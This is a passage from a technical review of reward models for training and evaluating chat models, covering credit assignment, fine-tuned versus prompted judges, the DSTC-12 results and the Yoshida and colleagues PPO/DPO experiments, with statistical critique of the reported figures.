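|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (Sotopia-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Separate credit raised both GPT-4o's rating and the human rating by about 0.4 over the earlier method. Adding the other two dimensions raised GPT-4o's rating by a further 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09, a gain too small to mean much with so few conversations. GPT-4o had supplied the training labels, although four other language models also preferred the three-dimension version.

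Dividing a conversation's score among its replies afterwards assumes that the replies caused the score and that a reader can tell which ones did. The first assumption fails when the user arrived in a good mood, or when the other character would have agreed to anything. The second fails when the evidence isn't in the text, as with the facial expressions in CANDOR.

### Rewarding the change after each reply

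Developers can also measure the conversation after every turn and reward the difference. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, did this for emotional support. Their simulated user starts with unmet needs for three kinds of empathy, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a judge updates these after each reply. The distance from having every need met, and the reward for reply *t*, are

$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

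In the driving test conversation, suppose the distance starts at 10:

| Reply | Distance afterwards | Reward | This and all later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Scolds | 9 | -1 | 3 |
| Apologises | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Plans the next test | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scolding now gets a negative reward even though the conversation ended well. Rewarding the distance itself would not work as well, because a poor reply late in a successful conversation would still look good. Yoshida and colleagues' method avoids this problem only because it compares replies to the same context. Full conversations held by a dialogue model diverge after the first reply, so their later replies don't share a context and can't be compared this way.

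The immediate change can also mislead, because a hard question may upset the user now but help her three turns later. MICA therefore uses the total in the last column as well. It compares this total with the totals at the same turn in other conversations, and it compares the immediate reward with those for all turns in the group. The advantage is a weighted average of the two results.

The next table gives scores on EMPA, the emotional support benchmark the team built its training environment from. REINFORCE++ is an algorithm that, like GRPO, needs no value function.

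| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, one reward per conversation | 56.8 | 73.6 |
| REINFORCE++, one reward per conversation | 57.2 | 74.2 |
| REINFORCE++, reward for each change | 62.8 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 68.4 | 84.2 |

Rewarding each change and taking later turns into account seem to help about equally. The gains were much smaller on tests that don't use this environment. For example, the 32B model's EQ-Bench score rose from 74.0 to 75.7. No humans rated the conversations, so MICA may partly have learned what this kind of simulated user responds to.

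Other recent methods also take their signal from the user's reaction. *EIBench* rewards a reply if the simulated user becomes less upset or more willing to engage. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into notes on individual replies. These notes guide the dialogue model during training but aren't available to it when it replies. All of these methods assume that the simulator or judge can track a person's state from turn to turn, which is harder than giving one rating at the end.

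### Separate feedback for replies and conversations

Some qualities belong to single replies, so developers can reward them directly and keep the conversation score for the rest. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LSTDial*, did this in two stages. They trained dialogue models first on feedback about single turns, to make replies more fluent, relevant and varied, and then on feedback about whole dialogues, to make them more coherent, engaging and informative. They report better results in human and automatic evaluations with four base models and two datasets. This order assumes that the second stage won't undo the first, and the second stage still has to connect a dialogue's score with particular replies.

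In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent with both turn-level and session-level rewards. Fixed rules scored each turn for repetition, length and style, while the session reward depended on whether the customer bought and whether the agent followed regulations. Simply adding the rewards can let the one that varies more dominate. The team therefore computed a separate advantage for each reward and put the two on the same scale before combining them, but every turn still received the full session reward.

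With simulated customers, 24.4 per cent of conversations ended in a sale, compared with 22.9 per cent for GRPO and 22.2 per cent before reinforcement learning. Repetition between turns was 2.7 per cent, against 15.3 per cent with GRPO. Scaling the rewards separately explains little of the improvement in sales, since simply adding them gave 24.1 per cent. Training on single turns instead of full conversations gave 21.6 per cent, which is lower than before reinforcement learning.

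Good replies don't always make a conversation successful. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated marketing conversations and found that higher response quality did not always lead to more sales. Turn-level feedback works best for faults such as repetition, which are bad in almost any conversation.

### Playing the conversation forward

The remaining option is to find out where a reply leads before scoring it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

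$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h, m, f)\right]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the reply, *f* is a simulated continuation, and *R* is the score for the whole conversation. *R* combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that includes several steps she didn't request. The other asks which tool she wants and how to handle errors. A judge that saw only the replies rated the code higher. When the score took later exchanges into account, the question rated higher because her answers led to a correct program. In document editing, looking one to three exchanges ahead gave better documents and shorter, more engaging conversations than any reward based on the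 reply alone. Wu and colleagues recommend looking two exchanges ahead to balance quality against computation.

They also tested the trained model with people, which few of these studies did. When 201 participants wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher and the work took 10.4 per cent less time than with Llama-3.1-8B without this training. Some users complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. However, writing a document has a clear goal, and there is no similar study for impressions such as trust.

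Looking ahead depends on how realistically the simulated user reacts. If the simulated user forgives a scolding too easily, the scolding will look harmless. A simulator can produce realistic wording without reacting as a real user would. GPT-4.1 rated Yang and colleagues' simulated customers at 4.897 for quality, slightly above human experts at 4.885, but that doesn't show that the simulated customers buy when real ones would. Chen and colleagues address this more directly by training their simulator on real dialogues and then rewarding it when its conversations develop as the real ones did.

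Simulating the rest of the conversation would also help Yoshida and colleagues deal with the missing turns. If a simulated user and the dialogue model supplied the other 28 turns, the reward model could score a full 32-turn conversation, as it did in its own training. For the 32,000 replies that DPO needs, even one continuation each would add 896,000 turns.

One continuation would not be enough, because chance can affect the score a lot over 28 turns. If the scores for continuations of the same reply have a standard deviation of 1, and one reply's true average is 0.2 higher than another's, each reply would need about 200 continuations for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Shorter continuations would be less noisy but would not remove the mismatch, since two more exchanges would extend a four-turn dialogue to only eight turns. It would probably be cheaper to collect ratings for short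 conversations and train the reward model on those as well.

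## Which agrees better with people, the fine-tuned model or the prompted judge?

In the test that Yoshida and colleagues ran, the larger fine-tuned model agreed with people far more closely than either prompted model did. Four scorers rated the 160 test conversations on the twelve impressions. One was an instruction-tuned model with a prompt and no further training, and another was GPT-3.5-turbo with a prompt. The other two were the fine-tuned models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ratings, starting with the metric on which the 7B model did best:

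| Metric | Fine-tuned 7B | Fine-tuned 1.8B | GPT-3.5, prompted | Untuned model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.18 | undefined |
| Respeak | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.25 | undefined |
| Empathetic | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Attentiveness | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Emotion | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Agency | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
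| Enjoyability | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Ease | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Topic | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.33 | -0.15 |
| Humanness | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Personality | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.27 | -0.06 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The two undefined entries are metrics on which the untuned model gave every conversation the same score.

A different set of 160 conversations would have given somewhat different figures. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation ρ is

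$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of conversations. The formula makes the intervals slightly too narrow for rank correlations, but it is close enough here. These are the intervals for each scorer's worst and best metric:

| Scorer | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | -0.15 (-0.30 to 0.01) | 0.14 (-0.02 to 0.29) |
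| GPT-3.5 | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.33) | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.53) |
| Fine-tuned 1.8B | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.45) | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.65) |
| Fine-tuned 7B | 0.76 (0.69 to 0.82) | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92) |

Even the 7B model's lowest interval lies above GPT-3.5's highest, so chance in the choice of test conversations can't explain the gap. The 1.8B model scored higher than GPT-3.5 on eleven metrics and equal on Humanness, but its lead is much less certain because the intervals overlap on every metric except Trust. Several of the metrics largely measure the same thing, so the eleven wins are not independent. If the team had fine-tuned only the 1.8B model, the benefit would have looked modest.

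GPT-3.5's correlation with the human ratings was lowest for trust, while both fine-tuned models had their highest correlation there. The crowdworkers may have used "trustworthy" in their own way, since casual chat about hobbies contains few claims to trust or doubt. A fine-tuned model could learn that use from the ratings, but a general model relying on the word's usual meaning would miss it.

### How good were the prompted judges?

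GPT-3.5-turbo was about two years old when the comparison appeared. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Yoshida, Mizukami and Kawano write that getting accurate rewards from prompts remains "extremely challenging" even for today's high-performing models, without naming any. The correlations in the 2025 papers can't support such a broad claim, because GPT-3.5 is the only well-known general model in them. Prompted models have improved since then. In the *REAL* experiments, for example, an untrained Qwen3-32B averaged 0.59 across four test sets, though the texts in them were much shorter than 32-turn conversations.

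Both 2025 papers discuss zero-shot and few-shot prompting, but neither includes a prompt or gives the number of scored examples in it. They also don't specify whether the judge saw the full statement that the crowdworkers rated or only a label such as "Empathetic". A judge given only the label would probably assess something different from what the crowdworkers rated.

The untuned model's scores may have a more basic problem. 吉田 and colleagues give the formula for them as

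$$\text{AIF} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=0}^{10} i \times P(C \mid i)$$

where AIF is the score from AI feedback. They describe *P* as the probability that the model generates score *i* in answer to the evaluation prompt. (Read literally, the notation means the probability of the conversation given the score, which is presumably a slip.) The formula resembles the expected score from direct-RLAIF, but it doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

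This can reverse the model's ranking. Suppose that after conversation A the model puts 60 per cent of its probability on numbers, with an average of 5, and the rest on words that might begin a sentence. After conversation B it puts only 30 per cent on numbers, with an average of 8. The formula gives A a score of 0.6 × 5 / 11, or 0.27, and B a score of 0.3 × 8 / 11, or 0.22. A scores higher even though the model's average number is higher for B, because the score partly measures how likely the model is to answer with a number.

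Dividing by 11 doesn't change the order of the scores, but it keeps them all below 1, which could explain the two undefined correlations. 吉田 and colleagues say that the model output only one kind of label for these metrics. That is odd for an average of probabilities, since 160 conversations would almost never get exactly the same value. But if the scores were rounded to whole numbers after the division, expected scores of 2 and 5 would become 0.18 and 0.45, and both would round to 0. This is only a guess, since neither paper mentions rounding.

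The column of near-zero correlations is therefore weak evidence about what the untuned model could do. A reliable comparison of the same model before and after fine-tuning would show the effect of the ratings most directly. Repeating the test with the probabilities rescaled and the decimals kept would take little work.

It is unclear whether GPT-3.5's scores came from the same formula. A better way of turning its probabilities into scores might have raised its correlations, but in other studies such changes usually shifted results by only a few points, so they would be very unlikely to close the gap between 0.29 and 0.81. A stronger model with a better prompt might come much closer, but that would need a new test.

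### Did the test contain familiar systems and raters?

Neither 2025 paper reports whether the same chatbots and crowdworkers appeared in the training and test conversations. If the split was random, each of the 25 chatbots that Sugiyama and colleagues built would have appeared in about 51 training and six test conversations.

A fine-tuned model could then learn to recognise a system by its style and predict that system's usual rating. Suppose differences between systems account for half of the variance in the ratings. A model that predicted only each system's average rating would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71. If differences in the raters' generosity accounted for another 15 per cent, and the model could recognise the raters too, the correlation would rise to √0.65, or 0.81. These shares are invented, but they show that a model could match the 7B model's average without judging the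 particular conversation. A prompted judge can't use this shortcut because it hasn't been given the systems' ratings.

It isn't known whether the 7B model did so. The 1.8B model reached only 0.43 with the same training data, so any shortcut wasn't easy to learn. A researcher could find out by testing on systems and raters that were left out of training. This is fairly simple with the original study's data, because every crowdworker talked to every system. The model could be trained on 20 systems and 26 workers, then tested only on conversations between the other five systems and the other six workers. There would be only 30 such pairings, so it would be best to repeat the test with different groups left out.

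Recognising systems, like recognising raters, would help little in dialogue training, because the replies being compared come from a single system.

### A test on newer chatbots

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges performed very well on test data like their training data but could not serve as a general substitute for GPT-4. It argued that there will always be new domains and tasks that fine-tuning did not cover. It also left out one comparison because the fine-tuned judge failed to follow general instructions. Both kinds of judge now use newer models, so the study is mainly useful as a warning about what to test.

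*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-12). Entrants had to predict people's ratings of whole chatbot conversations on ten dimensions, using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers supplied 185 conversations from early 2023 and early 2024 for development. The test set contained 120 conversations from late 2024 with six chatbots, including three that were not in the development data.

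Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) entered both kinds of scorer, which they describe in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. They prompted general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they also trained a separate regression model for each dimension. Like Yoshida and colleagues, they trained with squared error, but they used ModernBERT, a text encoder with 395 million parameters. They trained on half of the 185 conversations, plus 244 older ones from two other datasets, and used the other half of the 185 for validation. The older ratings covered different qualities, so the team matched them to the dimensions by judgement, using "likeable" for Empathy and "error recovery" for Skill.

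The table shows Spearman correlations before and after the move to newer chatbots. The baseline is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the organisers prompted to score all ten dimensions at once.

| Dimension | Prompting, validation | Prompting, test | Regression, validation | Regression, test | Baseline, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.30 | -0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Trust | 0.38 | 0.01 | -0.02 | 0.20 | -0.11 |
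| Skill | 0.33 | -0.22 | -0.09 | 0.07 | -0.10 |
| Talent | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Capability | 0.17 | 0.13 | -0.21 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Overall | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.79 | -0.10 | 0.23 |
| Non-repetition | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Proactivity | 0.01 | -0.15 | 0.79 | 0.08 | -0.02 |
| Curiosity | -0.02 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

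The competition ranked entries by the average size of their correlations, ignoring minus signs. The score for prompting fell from 0.22 to 0.15, and the score for regression fell from 0.42 to 0.15. A third method, which trained classifiers to sort conversations into score bands, fell from 0.38 to 0.14. Elizabeth and colleagues concluded that prompting generalised better. The prompted baseline came first overall, with 0.17.

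But ignoring the sign gives a scorer credit for ranking conversations backwards. Prompting's correlation of -0.22 for Skill counted as much as 0.22 would have, yet as a reward it would favour the less skilled conversations. When the signs are kept, as in the table's last row, regression has the highest test average at 0.13, followed by the baseline at 0.12, prompting at 0.06 and the classifiers at 0.01. Prompting's average still dropped less than regression's did.

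These averages are too small to be good evidence that either approach is better. With 120 conversations, a scorer giving random numbers would typically get about 0.07 on the official measure, and any single correlation between -0.18 and 0.18 is compatible with zero. Some dimensions had fewer ratings, which widens that range. Mendonça and colleagues also list only six participants for the test set, so a few people's habits could have considerably affected the results.

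### Why regression collapsed on four dimensions

Regression's decline came entirely from Relevance, Non-repetition, Proactivity and Curiosity, where its average fell from 0.75 to 0.05. On the other six, its average rose from 0.10 to 0.18, while prompting's fell from 0.31 to 0.03. Those six include Empathy and Trust, the two closest to the impressions that Yoshida and colleagues wanted to score.

Elizabeth and colleagues report that the four dimensions also shared a scale from 0 to 100 in the development data, yet most ratings were between 6 and 10. This would happen if some people rated out of 10 and others out of 100. Conversations rated out of 100 would then nearly always rank higher, whatever their quality. The development data came from two collections, made a year apart and with partly different chatbots. If each collection mostly used a different scale, a model could do very well just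 by telling the collections apart.

That trick would fail on the test set, where every rating on these dimensions was out of 10. A change of scale between training and test would not explain the failure by itself, because multiplying every rating by ten doesn't change the ranking. The trick is an inference from the published distributions, and ordinary overfitting to a small dataset probably also contributed. If the inference is right, the regression model's validation score of 0.79 for Relevance had little to do with relevance. Testing on conversations from the same collection couldn't reveal this, and the high correlations on JTransformer-Eval raise the same concern.

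Prompting also led to overfitting. For each dimension, Elizabeth and colleagues chose the combination of model, prompt and way of shortening the conversation that did best on the validation data. With so many combinations and so few conversations, some would do well by luck. Their choice for Trust had a correlation of 0.38 on the validation set but 0.01 on the test set. The chosen prompts were zero-shot for eight of the ten dimensions, so adding examples usually gave no advantage. On average, the part of the conversation that the judge read affected its correlation slightly more than the choice of model did.

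The prompted judges were also asked different questions from the human raters. The raters judged Proactivity by whether replies moved the conversation along different topics, but the baseline's prompt asked whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs, and Elizabeth and colleagues' prompt used a similar definition. Both prompts produced Proactivity scores that correlated negatively with the raters' scores. For Curiosity, the raters judged how much the chatbot tried to get to know them, while the baseline's prompt asked about exploring the topic. Elizabeth and colleagues say that having the raters' instructions would have helped them define the dimensions. Prompting may therefore have performed poorly partly because the prompt writers lacked information that a developer who writes the questionnaire would have.

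All of the automatic scorers ranked Mistral's chatbot much higher than people did. Mendonça and colleagues think this is probably why correlations fell so much between development and test, but they don't explain why the chatbot scored so well. Training a dialogue model on such a scorer could teach it whatever traits raised the chatbot's scores, and checking the reward with another automatic scorer might not reveal the problem.

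DSTC-12 doesn't refute Yoshida and colleagues' result. Its trained models were far smaller than Yoshida's 7B model and had roughly a quarter as many training conversations, many with borrowed labels. The six chatbots in the test were also probably closer in quality than the 25 systems in JTransformer-Eval, which would make them harder to rank. But the size of the drop is a reason not to assume that a correlation of 0.8 will hold for other chatbots.

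### A quality that general models miss

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when a general model doesn't detect the quality being judged. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge spoken dialogue from the audio. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that can process speech, and fine-tuned it on 11,630 pairs of dialogues with the pairwise loss standard in RLHF.

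Most pairs contained a recording of people talking and a synthetic version with the same words. The recording counted as better. The remaining pairs contrasted dialogue in a written style with a more conversational rewrite, both spoken by the same synthesiser, and the rewrite counted as better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each scorer put in the intended order, where guessing would give 50:

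| Scorer | Human over synthetic speech | Spoken over written style |
|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward 7B | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| SDiaReward 3B | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, before training | 51.9 | 49.2 |

GPT-4o Audio did hardly better than guessing when the words were the same and only the sound differed. Fine-tuning raised another model from a similarly poor score to nearly 97 per cent. On conversational style, which is visible in the words, the three commercial models did slightly better than the fine-tuned model without any fine-tuning. The difference between 97.2 and 98.8 per cent is only four of the 250 style pairs.

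Unlike the DSTC-12 regression models, the 7B version of SDiaReward remained accurate when the speech synthesiser changed. Its training data used a single synthesiser, but when Lu and colleagues tried three others, it still scored the human recording higher in 98.3, 95.3 and 90.9 per cent of pairs. The lowest figure came from a synthesiser designed for dialogue, which the researchers regard as the most natural of the three. With that synthesiser, the 3B model scored the human recording higher in only 72.7 per cent of pairs. On pairs made from acted dialogue in the original test, its accuracy was 55.4 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for the 7B model. As with Yoshida and colleagues' two models, performance depended on the base model as well as the labels.

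However, this benchmark doesn't directly measure agreement with people, because the way each pair was made determined the right answer. Lu and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 75 pairs. On the 20 chosen at random, the annotators agreed with the intended answer 76.7 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 76.4 per cent over both kinds of pair, matches the intended answer about as often as the annotators did, and SDiaReward matches it much more often.

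The 7B model got 3.3 per cent of all test pairs wrong, and in a sample of these errors, annotators chose the intended answer 93.3 per cent of the time. If the 20 random pairs are representative, the model and an annotator would both choose the intended answer in about 73.6 per cent of pairs and both choose the other in about 0.2 per cent, so they would agree on roughly 74 per cent. Gemini's agreement with annotators could be lower or higher, depending on whether it makes the same choices as they do on the disputed pairs. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, the figure would be 64 per cent. With only 20 pairs, these numbers are very uncertain, but the fine-tuned model's real lead over Gemini is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

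Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are also no longer current. Newer models may be better at distinguishing human from synthetic speech, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at this than the smaller Flash version.

### When each is the better choice

A fine-tuned model is the better choice when the conversations it will score closely resemble those it was trained on, for example when a company wants to monitor an existing chatbot with the same users and the same questionnaire. Even learning which kinds of user give high ratings could help there, because the aim is to predict those ratings. Fine-tuning still needs a good enough base model.

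Neither kind is reliably better on unfamiliar chatbots. In DSTC-12, regression did better on Empathy and Trust, while the prompted baseline did better on Relevance and Non-repetition. *REAL* reports similarly mixed results for fine-tuned judges that write their scores, which did better than their base models on most unfamiliar test sets but not all. A developer working with an unfamiliar chatbot therefore needs some new human ratings just to choose a scorer. If the true correlation is about 0.5, estimating it to within 0.1 takes roughly 220 rated conversations. Comparing two scorers on the same conversations usually takes fewer, because both score the same difficult cases.

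Training a dialogue model creates this situation even when the starting model is familiar, because its replies become less like the rated data as they change. A fine-tuned scorer that was the right choice at the start of training may not be at the end, so some of the new ratings should cover replies from the partly trained model.

Fine-tuning is easiest to justify when a metric has an unusual meaning or depends on something that general models overlook. Ratings can teach a model what "Empathetic" meant to a group of crowdworkers, or which features of a voice make it sound human. But an unusual meaning is sometimes easy to put into words. Giving a current model the exact statement that people rated takes little effort, and if its scores agree with people's about as well as people's scores agree with each other, fine-tuning can add little.

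None of these comparisons tests what a dialogue reward has to do, which is choose between two text replies to the same user based on an impression such as trust. Yoshida and colleagues already have suitable data. For each of twelve metrics, their human rater ranked three replies to the same context in 100 examples, which gives up to 3,600 pairs in total, less any ties. Measuring how often the reward model and a current prompted judge each agree with the rater on these pairs would answer the question more directly than another correlation over whole conversations.

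## Do dialogue models trained on a fine-tuned reward model get better?

Yoshida and colleagues used their 7B reward model to train two Japanese chat models of about the same size, calm2-7b-chat ("calm") and youri-7b-chat ("youri"). They trained each model once with PPO and once with DPO for each of the twelve impressions, which made 48 trained models. They took the training contexts from JEmpatheticDialogues and kept a tenth of its 20,000 dialogues for testing. They then checked the reward, how predictable the replies were, and what one human rater thought of the replies.

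### DPO raised the reward and PPO did not

The table below gives rewards averaged over the twelve impressions, on the scale from 0 to 10. It also gives median perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

| | Reward | Change in reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm, before training | 5.24 | | 38.6 |
| calm, PPO | 5.25 | +0.01 | 41.5 |
| calm, DPO | 5.82 | +0.58 | 32.2 |
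| youri, before training | 5.07 | | 22.0 |
| youri, PPO | 5.04 | -0.04 | 39.3 |
| youri, DPO | 5.49 | +0.41 | 21.6 |

DPO raised the reward in all 24 of its runs, by between 0.30 and 0.76. The largest gain with PPO was 0.18, and training youri for Ease with PPO lowered the Ease reward by 0.38.

The comparison between the two algorithms is unfair because DPO ran for 120 epochs and PPO for two. If each training dialogue supplies one context, a PPO run used 32,000 contexts and a DPO run used 1.92 million pairs, counting repeats in both. The original RLHF work also used two epochs, but the results don't show that two were enough here. The team also chose the final DPO model by its lowest training loss, although they had used validation loss to choose the reward model.

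The perplexity of a reply of *n* tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)$$

where *x* is the context and *t_i* is the *i*-th token of the reply. A value of 38.6 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38.6 equally likely tokens. Yoshida and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. But they calculated it with the untrained version of each dialogue model, so it really measures how expected the reply was to the starting model. A stock phrase can do very well on that.

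High perplexities are more informative than small differences in perplexity. PPO on youri with the Ease reward produced a perplexity of 913.5, which suggests that the model had broken down. The untrained calm model has a perplexity of 42.12 in the Agency row and 38.55 in the Trust row, even though it is the same model in both, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

### Why a higher reward can't prove that replies improved

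The same reward model labelled the DPO pairs and scored the results. A gain of half a point therefore shows that the dialogue model learned to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, but not whether those responses are better.

A score can be thought of as true quality plus the scorer's error. Training that favours higher-scoring replies therefore favours both better replies and replies that the scorer overrates. Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 across replies. Picking the higher-scoring of two replies then raises the average score by 0.80 but average quality by only 0.40. With a worse scorer, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the average score rises more, by 1.26, but average quality rises less, by 0.25.

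People never rated these four-turn dialogues on the same scale, so we don't know whether users' ratings would also have risen from 5.2 to 5.8. A second reward model, trained on other raters' scores and not used to train the dialogue model, would have been a somewhat better check. The study also includes some human judgements, which are a better check still.

### What one rater preferred

For each metric and each dialogue model, a human rater saw 100 contexts with three replies: one from the untrained model, one from its PPO version and one from its DPO version. The rater ranked them from 1 (best) to 3 by the questionnaire statement, ignoring naturalness, and could give two replies the same rank. Yoshida and colleagues report the average ranks and a figure they call "Win". These are the results for DPO:

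| Metric | calm: reward gain | calm: Win | calm: rank before and after | youri: reward gain | youri: Win | youri: rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.76, 1.84 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.62, 1.59 |
| Attentiveness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.95, 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 2.01, 1.50 |
| Consistency | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.91, 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.48, 1.50 |
| Ease | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.74, 2.01 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.73, 1.90 |
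| Empathetic | 0.40 | 0.84 | 2.19, 1.44 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 1.97, 1.63 |
| Emotion | 0.70 | 0.78 | 2.07, 1.47 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.80, 1.68 |
| Enjoyability | 0.61 | 0.79 | 2.33, 1.57 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.00, 1.76 |
| Humanness | 0.49 | 0.58 | 1.99, 1.91 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 1.70, 1.49 |
| Personality | 0.59 | 0.83 | 2.14, 1.36 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 2.01, 1.58 |
| Respeak | 0.65 | 0.66 | 2.15, 1.80 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.87, 1.51 |
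| Topic | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.97, 1.86 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 1.77, 1.36 |
| Trust | 0.47 | 0.76 | 2.10, 1.56 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.90, 1.54 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.69 | 2.03, 1.67 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.82, 1.59 |

"Win" counts ties as successes, so it is easy to misread. An average of 0.69 means that the rater preferred the untrained reply in 31 per cent of cases, and preferred the trained one or saw no difference in the rest. For consistency on youri, Win was 0.68 even though the average rank did not improve (it went from 1.48 to 1.50).

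The average ranks give an estimate of how common ties were. Without ties, the three ranks for a context add up to 6, but the averages add up to 5.50 for calm and 5.23 for youri. If a tie for first place was ranked 1, 1, 3, each tied pair lowers the total by one. That means about 17 per cent of pairs tied on calm and 26 per cent on youri. (Ranking such a tie 1, 1, 2 would imply fewer ties.) Two equally good models would then get a Win of about 0.58 on calm and 0.63 on youri.

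DPO's 0.69 is above both of those figures, but by a smaller margin than it is above 0.5. If ties were spread evenly over the pairs, the rater preferred the DPO reply to the untrained one by about 52 per cent to 31 on calm and 43 to 31 on youri. The average rank improved on ten of the twelve metrics for each model, so the direction is fairly consistent. Ease got worse on both models even though its reward went up.

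This is moderately good evidence that DPO changed the replies in a way this rater liked, but weaker evidence that the reward was responsible. On calm, the rater also preferred the PPO replies to the untrained ones, with a Win of 0.65 and an average rank of 1.80 against 2.03. PPO had raised the reward by only 0.01, so something other than the reward must account for that preference. Neither 2025 paper mentions shuffling the replies or hiding which model wrote them, so the rater's expectations could have played some part.

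Metrics with larger reward gains didn't show stronger preferences either. On calm, Agency had the largest gain and one of the lowest Win figures, while Empathetic had the smallest gain and the highest Win. Across the twelve metrics, the Spearman correlation between reward gain and Win is about -0.2 for calm and 0.2 for youri, and neither differs reliably from zero. A real link could easily go undetected, because the gains fall in a narrow range and a Win based on 100 items is uncertain by about nine points in either direction.

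### One reply is not a conversation

The rater read single replies and never talked to the trained models, which makes several of the statements hard to judge. "Continuing the dialogue was easy" describes a participant's experience, so a person ranking someone else's conversation after a few turns has to guess. This may be partly why Ease had poor results. "I want to talk with this system again" is similarly hard to judge from one reply.

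So the study tests whether replies express an impression, but not what impression a whole conversation leaves, which the method was meant to address. Replies that show strong emotion might win side-by-side rankings but become tiresome by the tenth turn. Testing this would require people to hold full conversations with the trained and untrained models and fill in the original questionnaire.

Yoshida and colleagues could also have compared the twelve DPO versions of each dialogue model with one another, which would have taken less work. They compared each version only with its own starting point and its PPO counterpart. If the model trained for empathy does no better on empathy than the one trained for trust, the twelve rewards all trained the same general behavior. This is a real possibility because the human ratings are highly correlated.

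### Naturalness improved on one model of two

The same rater scored each reply for naturalness from 1 to 5. Averaged over the twelve metrics, the results are:

| | Before training | PPO | DPO | Metrics on which DPO raised naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.74 | 11 of 12 |
| youri | 2.08 | 1.80 | 2.04 | 6 of 12 |

Both PPO and DPO made calm's replies more natural. On youri, DPO made no difference on average and PPO made replies less natural on ten of the twelve metrics, so Yoshida and colleagues' conclusion that both methods made replies more natural holds for calm but not for youri. The untrained youri model's scores ranged from 1.91 to 2.33 across the twelve rounds, so a gap of 0.2 on a single metric is weak evidence of a change, but PPO's average drop of 0.28 is probably real.

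In the Japanese rating instructions, which 吉田 and colleagues print in full, 2 means "somewhat unnatural" and 3 means "neither". Even after DPO, the average reply from calm was slightly on the unnatural side, and youri's were plainly unnatural. Calm had more to gain from almost any extra training on this kind of dialogue than a good current model, which already writes natural Japanese. The same reward might help a current model less, or even harm it.

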